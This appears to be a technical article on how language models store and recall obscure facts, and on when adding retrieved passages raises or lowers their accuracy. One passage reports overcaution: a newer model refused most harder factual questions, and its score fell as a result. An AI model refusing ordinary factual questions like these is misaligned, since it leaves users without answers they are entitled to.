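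This explains much of the disagreement between the 2022 results. Half of a tenfold increase would add about 15 points in tier four but only 1 in tier seven, which is the size of the gain Mallen and colleagues saw. The questions are different, so the match is only suggestive, but it shows how scale can greatly help with moderately rare facts and barely help with very rare ones. The flat part of the curve may not stay flat. On tier six, the largest open-weight model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 16.5% without thinking, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%. On tier seven, the strongest models reached 22% to 28%, although some of those answers were probably lucky guesses and nine of the questions were too easy for the tier.

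The step pattern is partly built into the benchmark, because Li sorted questions by which models could answer them. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found more serious problems in an early version. Its code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's text, and about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems reduced the fit on open-weight models from an *R*² of 0.917 to 0.815 and cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that the method could not reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. The revised version, used for the figures above, no longer penalizes wrong answers and omits 89 doubtful questions.

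In every version of the analysis that Sturb and LawrenceC tried, newer open-weight models did no better on these questions than older ones of the same size. The revised paper estimates the change at 0.13 points a month between September 2023 and June 2026, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, models of a given size improved by about 2 points a month. Better training has made small models much better at reasoning without making them store more obscure facts. A small recent model may therefore need retrieval for rare facts about as much as an older one of the same size.

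Accuracy can also understate what a model has stored. Li scores a refusal as zero, the same as a wrong answer, and some models refuse far more often than others. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% overall, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the tier-five questions, up from 15% for 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the difference in scores is probably due to caution, though the scores can't prove that the newer model still has the facts stored.

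### Recall

Even a model that tries to answer may fail on a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a benchmark designed to distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't access. One of its facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test whether a model has encoded this, the researchers show it the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and ask it to continue. In another version, they keep the preceding text and end with a question about the bassist.

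To test recall, they remove the article and ask four questions. Two ask for the bassist in different words, and two run in reverse and ask which band Paterson formed. The model answers every question eight times, and another model marks the answers. A question's grade is

*g* = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers),

which leaves out answers that are only partly right or can't be marked. A model encodes a fact if *g* is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tests with the article text. It can recall the fact if *g* is above 0.5 on all four plain questions. The encoding tests never allow thinking, which here means writing out intermediate text before giving an answer. The recall tests run both with and without it.

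Calderon and colleagues began with the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick out hard-to-guess facts and write questions about them, then ran web searches to discard questions with more than one answer. This left 2,150 facts, on which they tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI. The table gives their results for eight of the models, as percentages of facts.

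| Model | Not encoded | Encoded but not recalled | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8.4 | 26.9 | 19.2 | 45.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 |
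| Gemma3-1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The rows fall slightly short of 100% because models sometimes answered with thinking after failing the encoding tests. According to the paper, frontier models such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encode 95% to 98% of the facts, though GPT-5.2 encodes only 92%. Without thinking, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 fail to recall between a quarter and two fifths of all the facts, and they have encoded nearly all of the facts they fail to recall.

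The definitions exaggerate this contrast somewhat. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it must pass four out of four to count as recalling it. Models often fail on the reverse questions, since they tend to do worse when a question reverses the order of the original text. But even without those questions, GPT-5 failed to recall 17% of the facts it had encoded. The article's opening may also let a model guess the missing name. Gemma3-1B had the same opening and completed only 14% of the facts, so easy guesses can't explain much of the result, although a stronger model may be better at guessing.

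Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. It directly recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded and 63.3% of the rare ones. Multiplying the two rates shows that it both encoded and directly recalled 84% of all the popular facts and 60% of all the rare ones. About 21 points of that 24-point gap come from recall and fewer than 4 from encoding.

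For smaller models, encoding is still a large part of the problem. In Google's Gemma3 family, the share of facts not encoded falls from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Larger models in this family also recall more of what they encode, with recall failures falling from 91% to 41% of encoded facts. As a share of all facts, recall failures rise from 13% to 32%. The paper takes this rise as a sign that scale mainly improves encoding, but larger models have also encoded more facts that they could fail to recall.

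Reverse questions suggest why models fail to recall facts they have stored. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts on direct questions, which follow the order of the article, but 74% on reverse questions. When the models could choose from four answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models and easier for nine. The models could evidently recognize the connection in both directions, but they lacked a cue for recalling the name, and a question that resembles the original text provides a better cue. This may also partly explain why rare facts are hard to recall, since they appear in fewer different contexts in the training data.

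### Thinking as a way to recall

Thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, narrowing the gap from about 21 points to 12.5. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. Models trained to think recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

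It is not obvious why thinking should help with these questions, since they need no chain of deductions. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall*, using three models whose thinking can be switched on or off without changing the weights. They sampled up to 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions and 1,000 from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions. Thinking raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer for every model on both datasets, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. Thinking therefore does more than slightly raise the probability of answers that were already likely.

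Part of the benefit of thinking comes from extra computation. The researchers replaced the text Gemini 2.5 Flash had generated while thinking with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. This still raised accuracy on a single answer from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the gain doesn't come only from switching the model into thinking mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance declined once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

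The content of the thinking also affects recall. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered Jitari Malla without thinking. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the thinking text, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking switched off. In this example, the model named the tenth king when given the other nine, but named the seventh when given meaningless text of similar length. Across both datasets, a short list of facts recovered most of the benefit of thinking, measured over many answers.

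Like the opening of the article in WikiProfile, the list of kings makes the prompt resemble text from which the model learned the fact. When a model thinks, it may be generating a similar cue for itself, though neither study tests this connection directly.

A cue of this kind can be wrong. The researchers used a search-enabled model to check the facts in each piece of thinking text. On EntityQuestions, final answers were correct 71.1% of the time when all the intermediate facts were true and 32.2% when at least one was false. Most of this difference is probably because harder questions produce more errors in both the intermediate facts and the final answers. Among attempts at the same question, those with false intermediate facts were still correct less often, but the difference was much smaller. Keeping only attempts with true facts would have raised accuracy from 56.9% to 59.8%, though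 this gain doesn't come from memory alone, because the facts were checked with web searches.

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested four reasoning models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions and found that, by default, the models don't reason as well as they can when recalling facts. Telling them to think step by step, which they don't need for mathematics, can improve their recall. Training that rewards correct answers can also improve it, which fits the gains that Fan and colleagues obtained on PopQA without supplying any new text.

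### Two different tails

WikiProfile finds that frontier models have stored almost all the facts it tests, while Li's benchmark finds that they miss most of its hardest questions. This apparent conflict arises mainly because the two benchmarks sample different parts of the long tail. WikiProfile's facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, even for its least-viewed pages. Calderon and colleagues describe these facts as relatively prominent and warn that the results may not carry over to other sources. Li's hardest tier includes questions about computer scientists whose work has only 10 to 50 citations. Many of those facts may appear in only a handful of documents, and none of them on a page that developers are likely to favour in training.

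The effect of thinking supports this reading. Across 30 pairs of models in Li's study, thinking raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points, with the largest gains in tiers three and four and none in tier seven. We would expect this pattern if the facts in the middle tiers are often in the weights but hard to reach, while those in the last tier are mostly missing. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Li did not test encoding separately and some models refuse more questions when they think. Running WikiProfile's completion test on the tier-seven questions would show how many of those facts the models have stored.

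These two kinds of failure look the same from outside, but they leave a system that can search with different options. If a frontier model fails on a little-read Wikipedia subject, thinking may recover the answer without a search, though it takes extra computation and carries some risk of inventing facts along the way. More thinking is unlikely to help with facts as obscure as those in tier seven. PopQA's subjects all have Wikipedia page-view counts, so they are probably closer to WikiProfile's facts than to Li's hardest ones. If so, a frontier model in 2026 may still miss many of the questions that GPT-3 missed in 2022, but more often because it can't recall the answer than because it never stored it.

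## What a retrieved passage adds and what it damages

Retrieved passages correct some of a model's answers and make others wrong. To measure the net effect, Mallen and colleagues gave their ten models the PopQA questions again, this time with one passage in each prompt.

### The 2022 retrieval experiment

Mallen and colleagues searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with either BM25 or Contriever and used the top result. This version of Contriever had extra training on MS MARCO, a set of Bing searches paired with passages. They also tried GenRead, in which the model writes its own passage about the question instead of retrieving one, then answers with that passage in the prompt.

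Contriever raised davinci-003's accuracy by about 7 points and helped smaller models much more. With Contriever, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model beat davinci-003 without retrieval, both on PopQA as a whole and on its 4,000 least popular questions, where davinci-003 scored 19% from memory. GPT-Neo's prompts included worked examples and davinci-003's did not, which may explain a little of that lead.

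The benefit of retrieval depended on a subject's popularity, measured here relative to other subjects with the same relation type. Retrieval clearly helped davinci-003 on less popular subjects, but on more popular ones the model's memory did as well or better. Contriever was the better retriever overall, but BM25 was better for the least popular subjects, which fits dense retrievers' trouble with rare names.

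GenRead, which has the model write its own passage, did little for small models but helped davinci-003 considerably, except on obscure subjects. The passage can't contain facts missing from the model's weights, so the gain presumably comes from better recall, as it does when newer models think before answering. GenRead is slow, taking the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model 70 seconds per question. With davinci-003, a thousand questions cost $0.46 closed-book, $2.80 with BM25, $3.08 with Contriever and $3.25 with GenRead.

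### Where the gains and losses come from

To find out why retrieval hurt on popular subjects, the researchers sorted the PopQA questions by whether davinci-003 answered correctly with and without Contriever's passage, then calculated each group's hit rate.

| davinci-003's answer | Share of questions | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the passage | 24% | 0.83 |
| Right only without it | 10% | 0.14 |
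| Right only with it | 17% | 0.88 |
| Wrong both ways | 49% | 0.11 |

Closed-book accuracy is 24 + 10 = 34%, and accuracy with retrieval is 24 + 17 = 41%. A retrieval gate that always chose correctly between the two would score 24 + 10 + 17 = 51%. Retrieval adds 17 points and loses 10, for a net gain of 7. The low hit rate in the second row suggests that most of the loss comes from failed searches.

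The paper does not do this arithmetic, but multiplying each share in its table by the corresponding hit rate and adding the results shows that the passage contained an answer for 19.9 + 1.4 + 15.0 + 5.4 = 41.7% of all questions. On those questions, closed-book accuracy was (19.9 + 1.4) / 41.7 = 51%, and the passage raised it to (19.9 + 15.0) / 41.7 = 84%. On the other 58.3%, by the same calculation, the passage lowered accuracy from 22% to 10%. Rounding in the published figures could shift these results by about a percentage point.

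The two groups differ even in closed-book accuracy (51% against 22%), which is measured without a passage. Subjects that a model remembers well are probably also easier to search for, and a common answer such as "United States" can turn up in a passage by chance. The effect of a passage is therefore the change in accuracy within each group, and comparing 84% with 10% would exaggerate it.

The same numbers show what happened to individual answers:

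| | Passage contains an answer | Passage doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 93% stay right | 32% stay right |
| Wrong closed-book | 74% become right | 4.5% become right |

When the search failed, davinci-003 lost about two thirds of the answers it would otherwise have got right. This loss only affects questions the model could already answer, so it matters most for famous subjects.

### When a passage is worth adding

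These quantities give a break-even rule. Let *h* be the hit rate, *g* the accuracy with a passage that contains an answer, *b* the accuracy with one that doesn't, and *m* the closed-book accuracy. Retrieval is worthwhile when

*h* · *g* + (1 − *h*) · *b* − *m* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost of searching and reading, expressed as the accuracy gain that would justify it.

As an illustration, suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering a question about a famous film from memory and a 10% chance for an obscure one. Suppose also that the top passage contains an answer 60% of the time for the famous film and 40% for the obscure one. The davinci-003 results above give *g* = 0.93*m* + 0.74(1 − *m*) and *b* = 0.32*m* + 0.045(1 − *m*).

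| | Famous film | Obscure film |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book accuracy (*m*) | 80% | 10% |
| Hit rate (*h*) | 60% | 40% |
| Accuracy if the passage has an answer (*g*) | 89% | 76% |
| Accuracy if it doesn't (*b*) | 27% | 7% |
| Expected accuracy with retrieval | 64% | 35% |
| Hit rate needed to break even, ignoring cost | 85% | 4% |

Retrieval lowers the score for the famous film by 16 points and raises it for the obscure one by 25, even though the search works better for the famous film. Almost any search is worth trying for the obscure film, because the model has so few correct answers from memory that retrieval could spoil.

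The rule assumes that somebody can estimate all these quantities before searching. It also treats every wrong answer as equally bad and counts a refusal as an error, which would be a poor assumption in medicine, for example. The worked example also assumes that, for a given subject, search is no more likely to succeed when the model knows the answer, and that davinci-003's average rates apply equally to famous and obscure films. In practice, retrieval may change a model's correct answers about famous facts less often than the average suggests, which would make it less harmful for the famous film.

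In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) used a similar calculation for models with up to 8 billion parameters. With retrieval, Qwen2.5-7B gained 8.0 points on the 81.5% of questions it couldn't answer alone and lost 51.2 points on the rest, a net loss of about 3 points. But a loss is to be expected here, because the search covered only about 2% of English Wikipedia and the top passage contained an answer for just 8.7% of questions.

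Pandey also reports that when the passage was certain to contain the answer's words, the model answered only 14.6% of the questions it couldn't answer from memory. This is weak evidence that small models can't extract answers from text, because many of those passages probably mention the answer in an unrelated context. The matching suggests that a 2% sample of Wikipedia covers three quarters of the questions, but the sample is unlikely to cover that many properly.

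### Famous subjects with little-known facts

Page views are only a rough guide to *m* and *h*, because famous subjects also have little-known facts. In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Seiji Maekawa and colleagues instead counted how often a question's subject appears in facts taken from the introductions of Wikipedia articles, and how often it appears there with the question's relation. On WiTQA, their dataset of 14,837 questions, closed-book accuracy rose consistently with both counts but did not rise consistently with page views.

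When asked a WiTQA question about where George H. W. Bush was educated, GPT-3.5 correctly answered Yale University from memory. BM25 then retrieved a passage about Bush's presidential library, which is on the Texas A&M campus, and the model changed its answer to Texas A&M. Bush is among the most frequently mentioned subjects in WiTQA, but his education is a less common topic than most facts in the dataset.

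The researchers divided the questions at the median of each count. When both the subject and the fact were common, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored above 80% from memory. When the subject was common but the fact was rare, BM25's hit rate fell below 60%, its lowest in any group, because it had to pick the right passage from many that mention the subject. The largest models did as well from memory. When both were rare, search did better than even GPT-4's memory.

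Maekawa and colleagues also tested GTR and BGE, newer dense retrievers trained on question-answering data. Their hit rates were higher than every model's closed-book accuracy in all four groups, yet adding their passages still lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on the most common facts. The break-even rule explains why. A model that is right 80% of the time needs a hit rate well above 80% to benefit from retrieval if bad passages turn most of its correct answers into wrong ones.

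Some of this loss came from refusals, because GPT models often replied that the context did not provide the information. Such a reply counts as an error even though it misleads nobody. All ten models improved when the passage supported the answer, and the smallest, with 60 million parameters, reached 78.1%. Using the two counts to choose between memory and retrieval improved accuracy by up to 10.1%.

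### Passages that really answer the question

A hit, like the passage about *The Faculty*, doesn't always answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter standard, under which a context is sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible, definite answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The test doesn't require the answer to be true, so a program can apply it without an answer key.

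The researchers labelled 115 difficult examples by hand, some of them from PopQA. A check for the answer's words matched their labels 81% of the time, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one example, matched them 93% of the time. About 13% of the contexts that contained the answer's words were insufficient, and the word check missed about 24% of the sufficient contexts. Hit rates may be more accurate on ordinary questions, but the 84% and 10% derived from the PopQA table probably mix some useful passages with useless ones.

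Models gave some wrong answers even when the context was sufficient, so perfect search would not remove every error. They also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Many of these answers came from memory, but some were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and in other cases the text supplied one missing step or clarified an ambiguous question. A system that refused to answer whenever the context was insufficient would lose all these correct answers.

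Retrieved text also made models less willing to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without it and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. A model that declines every question is probably responding to the prompt as much as to its own ignorance, so the Gemini figure shouldn't count for much. But the drop in abstention still matters for the break-even rule, because retrieval can turn refusals into false answers without changing accuracy.

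### How much irrelevant text still hurts

Irrelevant text still lowers the accuracy of recent models. The November 2026 model report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* compares accuracy on factual questions when the model gets no documents and when it gets documents that don't contain the answer. The documents lowered accuracy by 30% to 40% in relative terms, so a model that scored 50% without them would score 30% to 35% with them. After the model was trained on questions with irrelevant documents, the relative loss was 10%.

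Training can help this much because the facts are still in the weights. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave Llama-3.1-8B five passages at a time. On TriviaQA questions where none of the five was relevant, it scored 39.8%. After training on 800 questions from a different dataset, with deliberately misleading passages, it scored 68.9%. Those 800 unrelated questions could not have taught it that many answers, so it must have learned to use its memory when the passages didn't help. On PopQA, the same training raised accuracy from only 8.7% to 21.6%, presumably because the model had memorized fewer of those facts.

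In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to see how irrelevant text does damage. They put sentences in front of "The capital of Germany is" and measured how much the score for "Berlin" changed. Adding "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently" lowered the score by 2.3, which cuts the odds of "Berlin" against a competitor with an unchanged score to about a tenth.

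The model's information about Germany stayed largely intact. But some attention heads, which move information between words, shifted part of their attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence, so they contributed less to the right answer. Blocking about ten heads from reading the added text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks. This required no retraining and mostly preserved the benefit of useful passages.

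Results for the strongest models are more encouraging, though the measures need careful interpretation. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 5 to 100 passages from ordinary searches. Every model had a no-degradation rate above 75%, meaning that its answer with retrieval was at least as good as its answer without retrieval in more than 75% of trials. The researchers describe the models as surprisingly robust.

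But a question that a model gets wrong both with and without retrieval also counts as no degradation. By the same measure, davinci-003 would have scored 90% on PopQA, since retrieval turned only 10% of its answers from right to wrong. Retrieval can therefore do substantial harm even when the rate is above 75%. The comparison doesn't show that davinci-003 was more robust than GPT-5, because the questions and numbers of passages differ.

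Cao and colleagues also estimated that perfect robustness would add 8 points to GPT-5's performance and 15 to Qwen3-4B's. They calculated this by keeping each model's best answer across attempts that varied the number and order of passages. Some of those best answers would have been lucky, so the estimates are upper limits.

Adding more passages to raise the hit rate can also make a model less accurate. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), accuracy fell even when the added text was only blank space. With 30,000 blank tokens, two small open models lost at least 7% on every task, while closed models generally lost less. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) kept the length fixed and varied the share of misleading documents. The first small fraction caused most of the drop in performance, so removing misleading documents helped little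 unless almost none remained.

### Whether better search removes the harm

A better retriever finds the answer more often, but the irrelevant passages it returns may also be more likely to mislead the model. Amiraz and colleagues measured how distracting an irrelevant passage is by telling a model to decline if the passage didn't contain the answer, then calculating the probability that it would answer anyway. Stronger retrievers returned irrelevant passages that were more distracting, especially near the top of the results. Adding one highly distracting passage beside a correct one lowered models' scores by 6 to 11 points, and even Llama-3.3-70B fell from 81.1% to 75.2%.

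In the break-even rule, better search therefore raises *h* but may lower *b*. The rise in *h* is likely to matter more. If *b* fell from 10% to 5% in the davinci-003 results, an increase in the hit rate from 42% to 46% would make up for it. A better retriever can thus raise average accuracy while making some individual answers worse.

*RAGFlip* (2026) documents some of these individual losses on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. BM25 found a supporting passage in its top ten for 6,484 questions, and replacing it with BGE lost the supporting passages for 143 of them. The model had answered only 24 of those 143 correctly with BM25's passages, and it got all 24 wrong with BGE's. Dense retrievers also have difficulty with rare names. According to *RPDR* (2026), many obscure names in PopQA differ only by small fragments, and dense retrievers tend to match the common part, such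 as "John".

Even a system built around lookups can lose correct answers by searching more. *Co-LMLM* describes a small model that queries an outside store of facts as it writes. Forcing a lookup on each of 1,399 PopQA test questions corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct ones wrong, a net gain of less than 3 percentage points. In a sample of 45 of the system's errors, 32 came from retrieving the wrong facts and only one from misusing a correct one.

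Ordinary search may add almost nothing for models with strong memories. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) tested models on questions about images, using a simple search that found the right material roughly 27% to 38% of the time. In three sets of results, the search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 6 to 23 points. Gemini-3.1-Pro had better closed-book scores, and the search changed its accuracy by no more than about a point either way. Giving Gemini the correct evidence raised its accuracy by 30 to 39 points. These figures fit the break-even rule well, but they may not apply to text questions, because part of the difficulty here is recognizing what an image shows.

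None of these results directly shows whether a frontier model in 2026 still loses accuracy on PopQA's popular subjects. The closest comparison is *ADAM* (2025), which groups biographical questions by how famous the person is. Without retrieval, GPT-4 scored about 65% on the least famous people and over 90% on the most famous. With retrieval, most scores for closed models rose above 95%, although a gap between famous and obscure people remained. Good enough search can evidently avoid harm on famous subjects, but these questions are all about people, and search may fail more often on a wider range of subjects.

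## Retrieving only below a popularity threshold

Because retrieval helps on obscure subjects but can do harm on famous ones, a system that can tell the two apart before searching should beat both a system that always searches and one that never does. Adaptive Retrieval, the rule proposed in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, uses page views to do this. It has four steps:

1. Identify the question's subject and relation type. "Who was the director of Black?" gives the film *Black* and the relation "director".
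2. Look up the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views.
3. Compare them with the threshold for that relation type.
4. If the page views are below the threshold, search and add the top passage to the prompt. Otherwise, have the model answer from memory.

Each relation type has its own threshold because models can guess some kinds of fact, such as countries, even about obscure subjects.

### Fitting the thresholds

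Suppose a relation type has *n* questions, and the subject of question *i* has *v*ᵢ page views. Let *m*ᵢ be 1 if the model answers correctly from memory and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p*ᵢ be the same for its answer with a passage. The best threshold *τ* is the one that maximizes

*A*(*τ*) = (1/*n*) · (Σ *p*ᵢ over questions with *v*ᵢ < *τ* + Σ *m*ᵢ over the rest),

which the paper calls adaptive accuracy. The model has to answer every question twice, once with a passage and once without. After that, testing another threshold takes only addition, so Mallen and colleagues could find the best one by brute force.

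The following invented example has ten questions about film directors. The last column gives the total number of correct answers if the system searches for the film in that row and every less popular one.

| Film | Monthly page views | Right from memory | Right with a passage | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | No | Yes | 6 |
| B | 150 | Yes | No | 5 |
| C | 400 | No | Yes | 6 |
| D | 900 | No | Yes | 7 |
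| E | 2,000 | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| F | 5,000 | No | Yes | 8 |
| G | 12,000 | Yes | No | 7 |
| H | 30,000 | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| I | 90,000 | No | No | 7 |
| J | 400,000 | Yes | No | 6 |

Never searching gets 5 answers right, and always searching gets 6. Raising the threshold past a film switches that film from memory to search, which gains an answer if only search gets it right and loses one if only memory does. The best total is 8, from any threshold between 5,000 and 12,000. A perfect gate would get 9, because it would also answer film B from memory. A threshold low enough to do that would get C, D and F wrong, because they are more popular than B and would also be answered from memory.

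If film F had not been in the sample, any threshold between 900 and 12,000 would have done equally well. A threshold fitted to a few questions therefore depends partly on which questions happen to be sampled, and its accuracy on those questions tends to overestimate its accuracy on new ones. Mallen and colleagues fitted the thresholds on 75% of PopQA, measured accuracy on the other 25%, and reported the average over 100 random splits.

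### Accuracy and cost

The best result on PopQA was 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treats every question alike. It came from davinci-003 with Contriever and GenRead combined. GenRead, in which the model writes its own passage, replaced plain closed-book answers.

This 46.5% is for a choice between Contriever and GenRead, so it can't be compared directly with the 51% that a perfect gate would score when choosing between Contriever and plain closed-book answers. The two figures therefore don't show how much of the possible gain over Contriever's 41% popularity captures. The paper doesn't give a perfect gate's score for Contriever and GenRead, which is probably higher than 51% because GenRead helped davinci-003 considerably.

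Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained little from the threshold. They can answer so few questions from memory that retrieval is nearly always the better choice, and with the fitted thresholds they retrieved text for almost every question. The 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model answered more than 20% of questions without retrieval. Davinci-003 did so for 60% when paired with BM25.

Skipping searches also saves money, since a passage makes the prompt longer. The paper's introduction mentions halving the cost of using GPT-3, and its prices make this plausible. A thousand questions cost $2.80 with BM25 and $0.46 without retrieval, so searching for 40% of them costs

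0.4 × $2.80 + 0.6 × $0.46 = $1.40.

The most accurate combination, which mixes Contriever and GenRead and reaches 46.5% accuracy, does not halve the cost. Each method costs more than $3 per thousand questions, so any mixture of the two does too.

Adaptive Retrieval cut running times by at most 9% compared with always retrieving, because the open models in this test still searched for most questions. The saving was small even though a retrieved passage almost doubled the time the 6-billion-parameter model took to answer. On EntityQuestions, where most subjects are obscure, Adaptive Retrieval was only as accurate as always retrieving, but it cut GPT-3 costs by 15%. If prices per question were similar to those on PopQA, it would have skipped the search for just under a fifth of the questions.

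### Why the thresholds need refitting

A good threshold lies roughly where retrieval stops being more accurate than memory. A model with better recall lowers that point, because it can answer questions about less popular subjects unaided, while a better retriever raises it. Changing the prompt or the document collection can also move it. So can a general rise or fall in Wikipedia traffic, because the threshold is measured in page views.

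Labruna, Campos and Azkune (2024), in *When to Retrieve*, refitted the rule for Llama-2-7B, using Contriever as the retriever. The best threshold was 707,000 page views, which left only about one PopQA question in 700 to the model's memory, so the rule was practically the same as always retrieving. This kind of rule skips retrieval more often with strong models. A similar one in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* retrieved text for 43.0% of questions with Llama-2-70B but only 27.7% with GPT-4.

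Refitting is cheap if suitable questions already exist. At 2022 prices, running davinci-003 on three quarters of PopQA, both with and without Contriever, would cost about $38. Finding the questions is harder because each relation type needs its own set with known answers. PopQA, for example, has none about spouses.

### Questions that don't fit the rule

PopQA records the subject and relation type of each question, so the reported results include no errors from identifying them. In ordinary use, a program has to work them out from the user's words. If it takes *Black* to mean the colour, the rule compares the wrong page views with the threshold. Labruna and colleagues object that popularity scores aren't available in realistic question answering. This is partly right, but the difficulty is in identifying the subject, since anyone can look up page views once they know it.

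Some questions, such as "Why do cats purr?", have no particular subject to look up, and others have several. "Which of these two films came out first?" might pair a famous film with an obscure one, and the model needs to know both dates. Using the lower of the two page-view counts would be cautious, while the average could be high even when one film is obscure. If one film has 50 views a month and the other 100,000, the average is about 50,000.

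The rule can fail badly for recent events. A film released last month may have millions of page views, so the rule would skip retrieval even though a model trained last year had little or nothing about the film in its training data. The same problem can arise with an older subject if a fact about it has changed, as when a well-known company appoints a new chief executive.

A subject without a Wikipedia page has no page views. If the system counts this as zero, it will search for the answer, which is sensible because the model's memory probably contains little about the subject. But a search limited to Wikipedia won't find an article about it, so the system would need a wider collection of documents.

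A gate based on page views leaves questions about obscure facts on famous subjects to the model's memory, which often lacks the answer. The gate in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* instead counts mentions of the subject and of the fact, and retrieves only if both counts are low. With thresholds fitted for each relation type on half of the dataset, it improved on the fixed methods by 7.7% for Llama-2-70B, 10.1% for GPT-3.5 and 8.1% for GPT-4.

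But with this threshold, the model also answers from memory when asked obscure facts about famous subjects. BM25 had its lowest hit rate on these questions, so a better rule for when to retrieve would be of limited use without better search.

### Gates that use only features of the question

Page views are one of many features that a system can use to decide whether to retrieve without running the model. Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, tested 27 such features in seven groups. Besides popularity, the features included the number of Wikidata facts about each subject, how often its name occurs in a large text collection, the type of question (such as counting or comparing), and whether the question takes several steps to answer. Another group scored the relevance of the retrieved text, so it could not avoid any searches because the text had to be retrieved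 first.

For each group, the researchers trained classifiers to predict whether a question needed retrieval. The popularity classifier handled questions with several subjects by using the lowest, highest and average page views of those subjects. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B with BM25 retrieval on 500 questions from each of six datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent, counting an answer as correct if it contains the expected one.

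| Dataset | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Popularity gate | Searches per 100 questions | Perfect gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 92 | 60.8 |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 100 | 36.0 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 15 | 73.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 35.6 | 84 | 50.0 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.0 | 94 | 46.0 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 96 | 16.4 |
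| Average | 32.8 | 38.4 | 38.5 | 80 | 47.1 |

On average, the popularity gate scored 0.1 points higher than always retrieving, a difference well within chance. It mostly learned which fixed policy suited each dataset, retrieving for nearly every question in SQuAD and for few in TriviaQA. Using the better fixed policy on each dataset would have averaged 38.9%, slightly more than the gate. The perfect gate's 47.1% shows that choosing well for each question could have helped a lot, but page views didn't identify which questions to retrieve for.

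The other groups did little better, averaging between 38.2% and 38.8%, and all the external features combined gave 38.0%. Popularity also largely duplicates other features. It correlates so strongly with the number of Wikidata facts about a subject that the researchers left it out of some of their combined gates.

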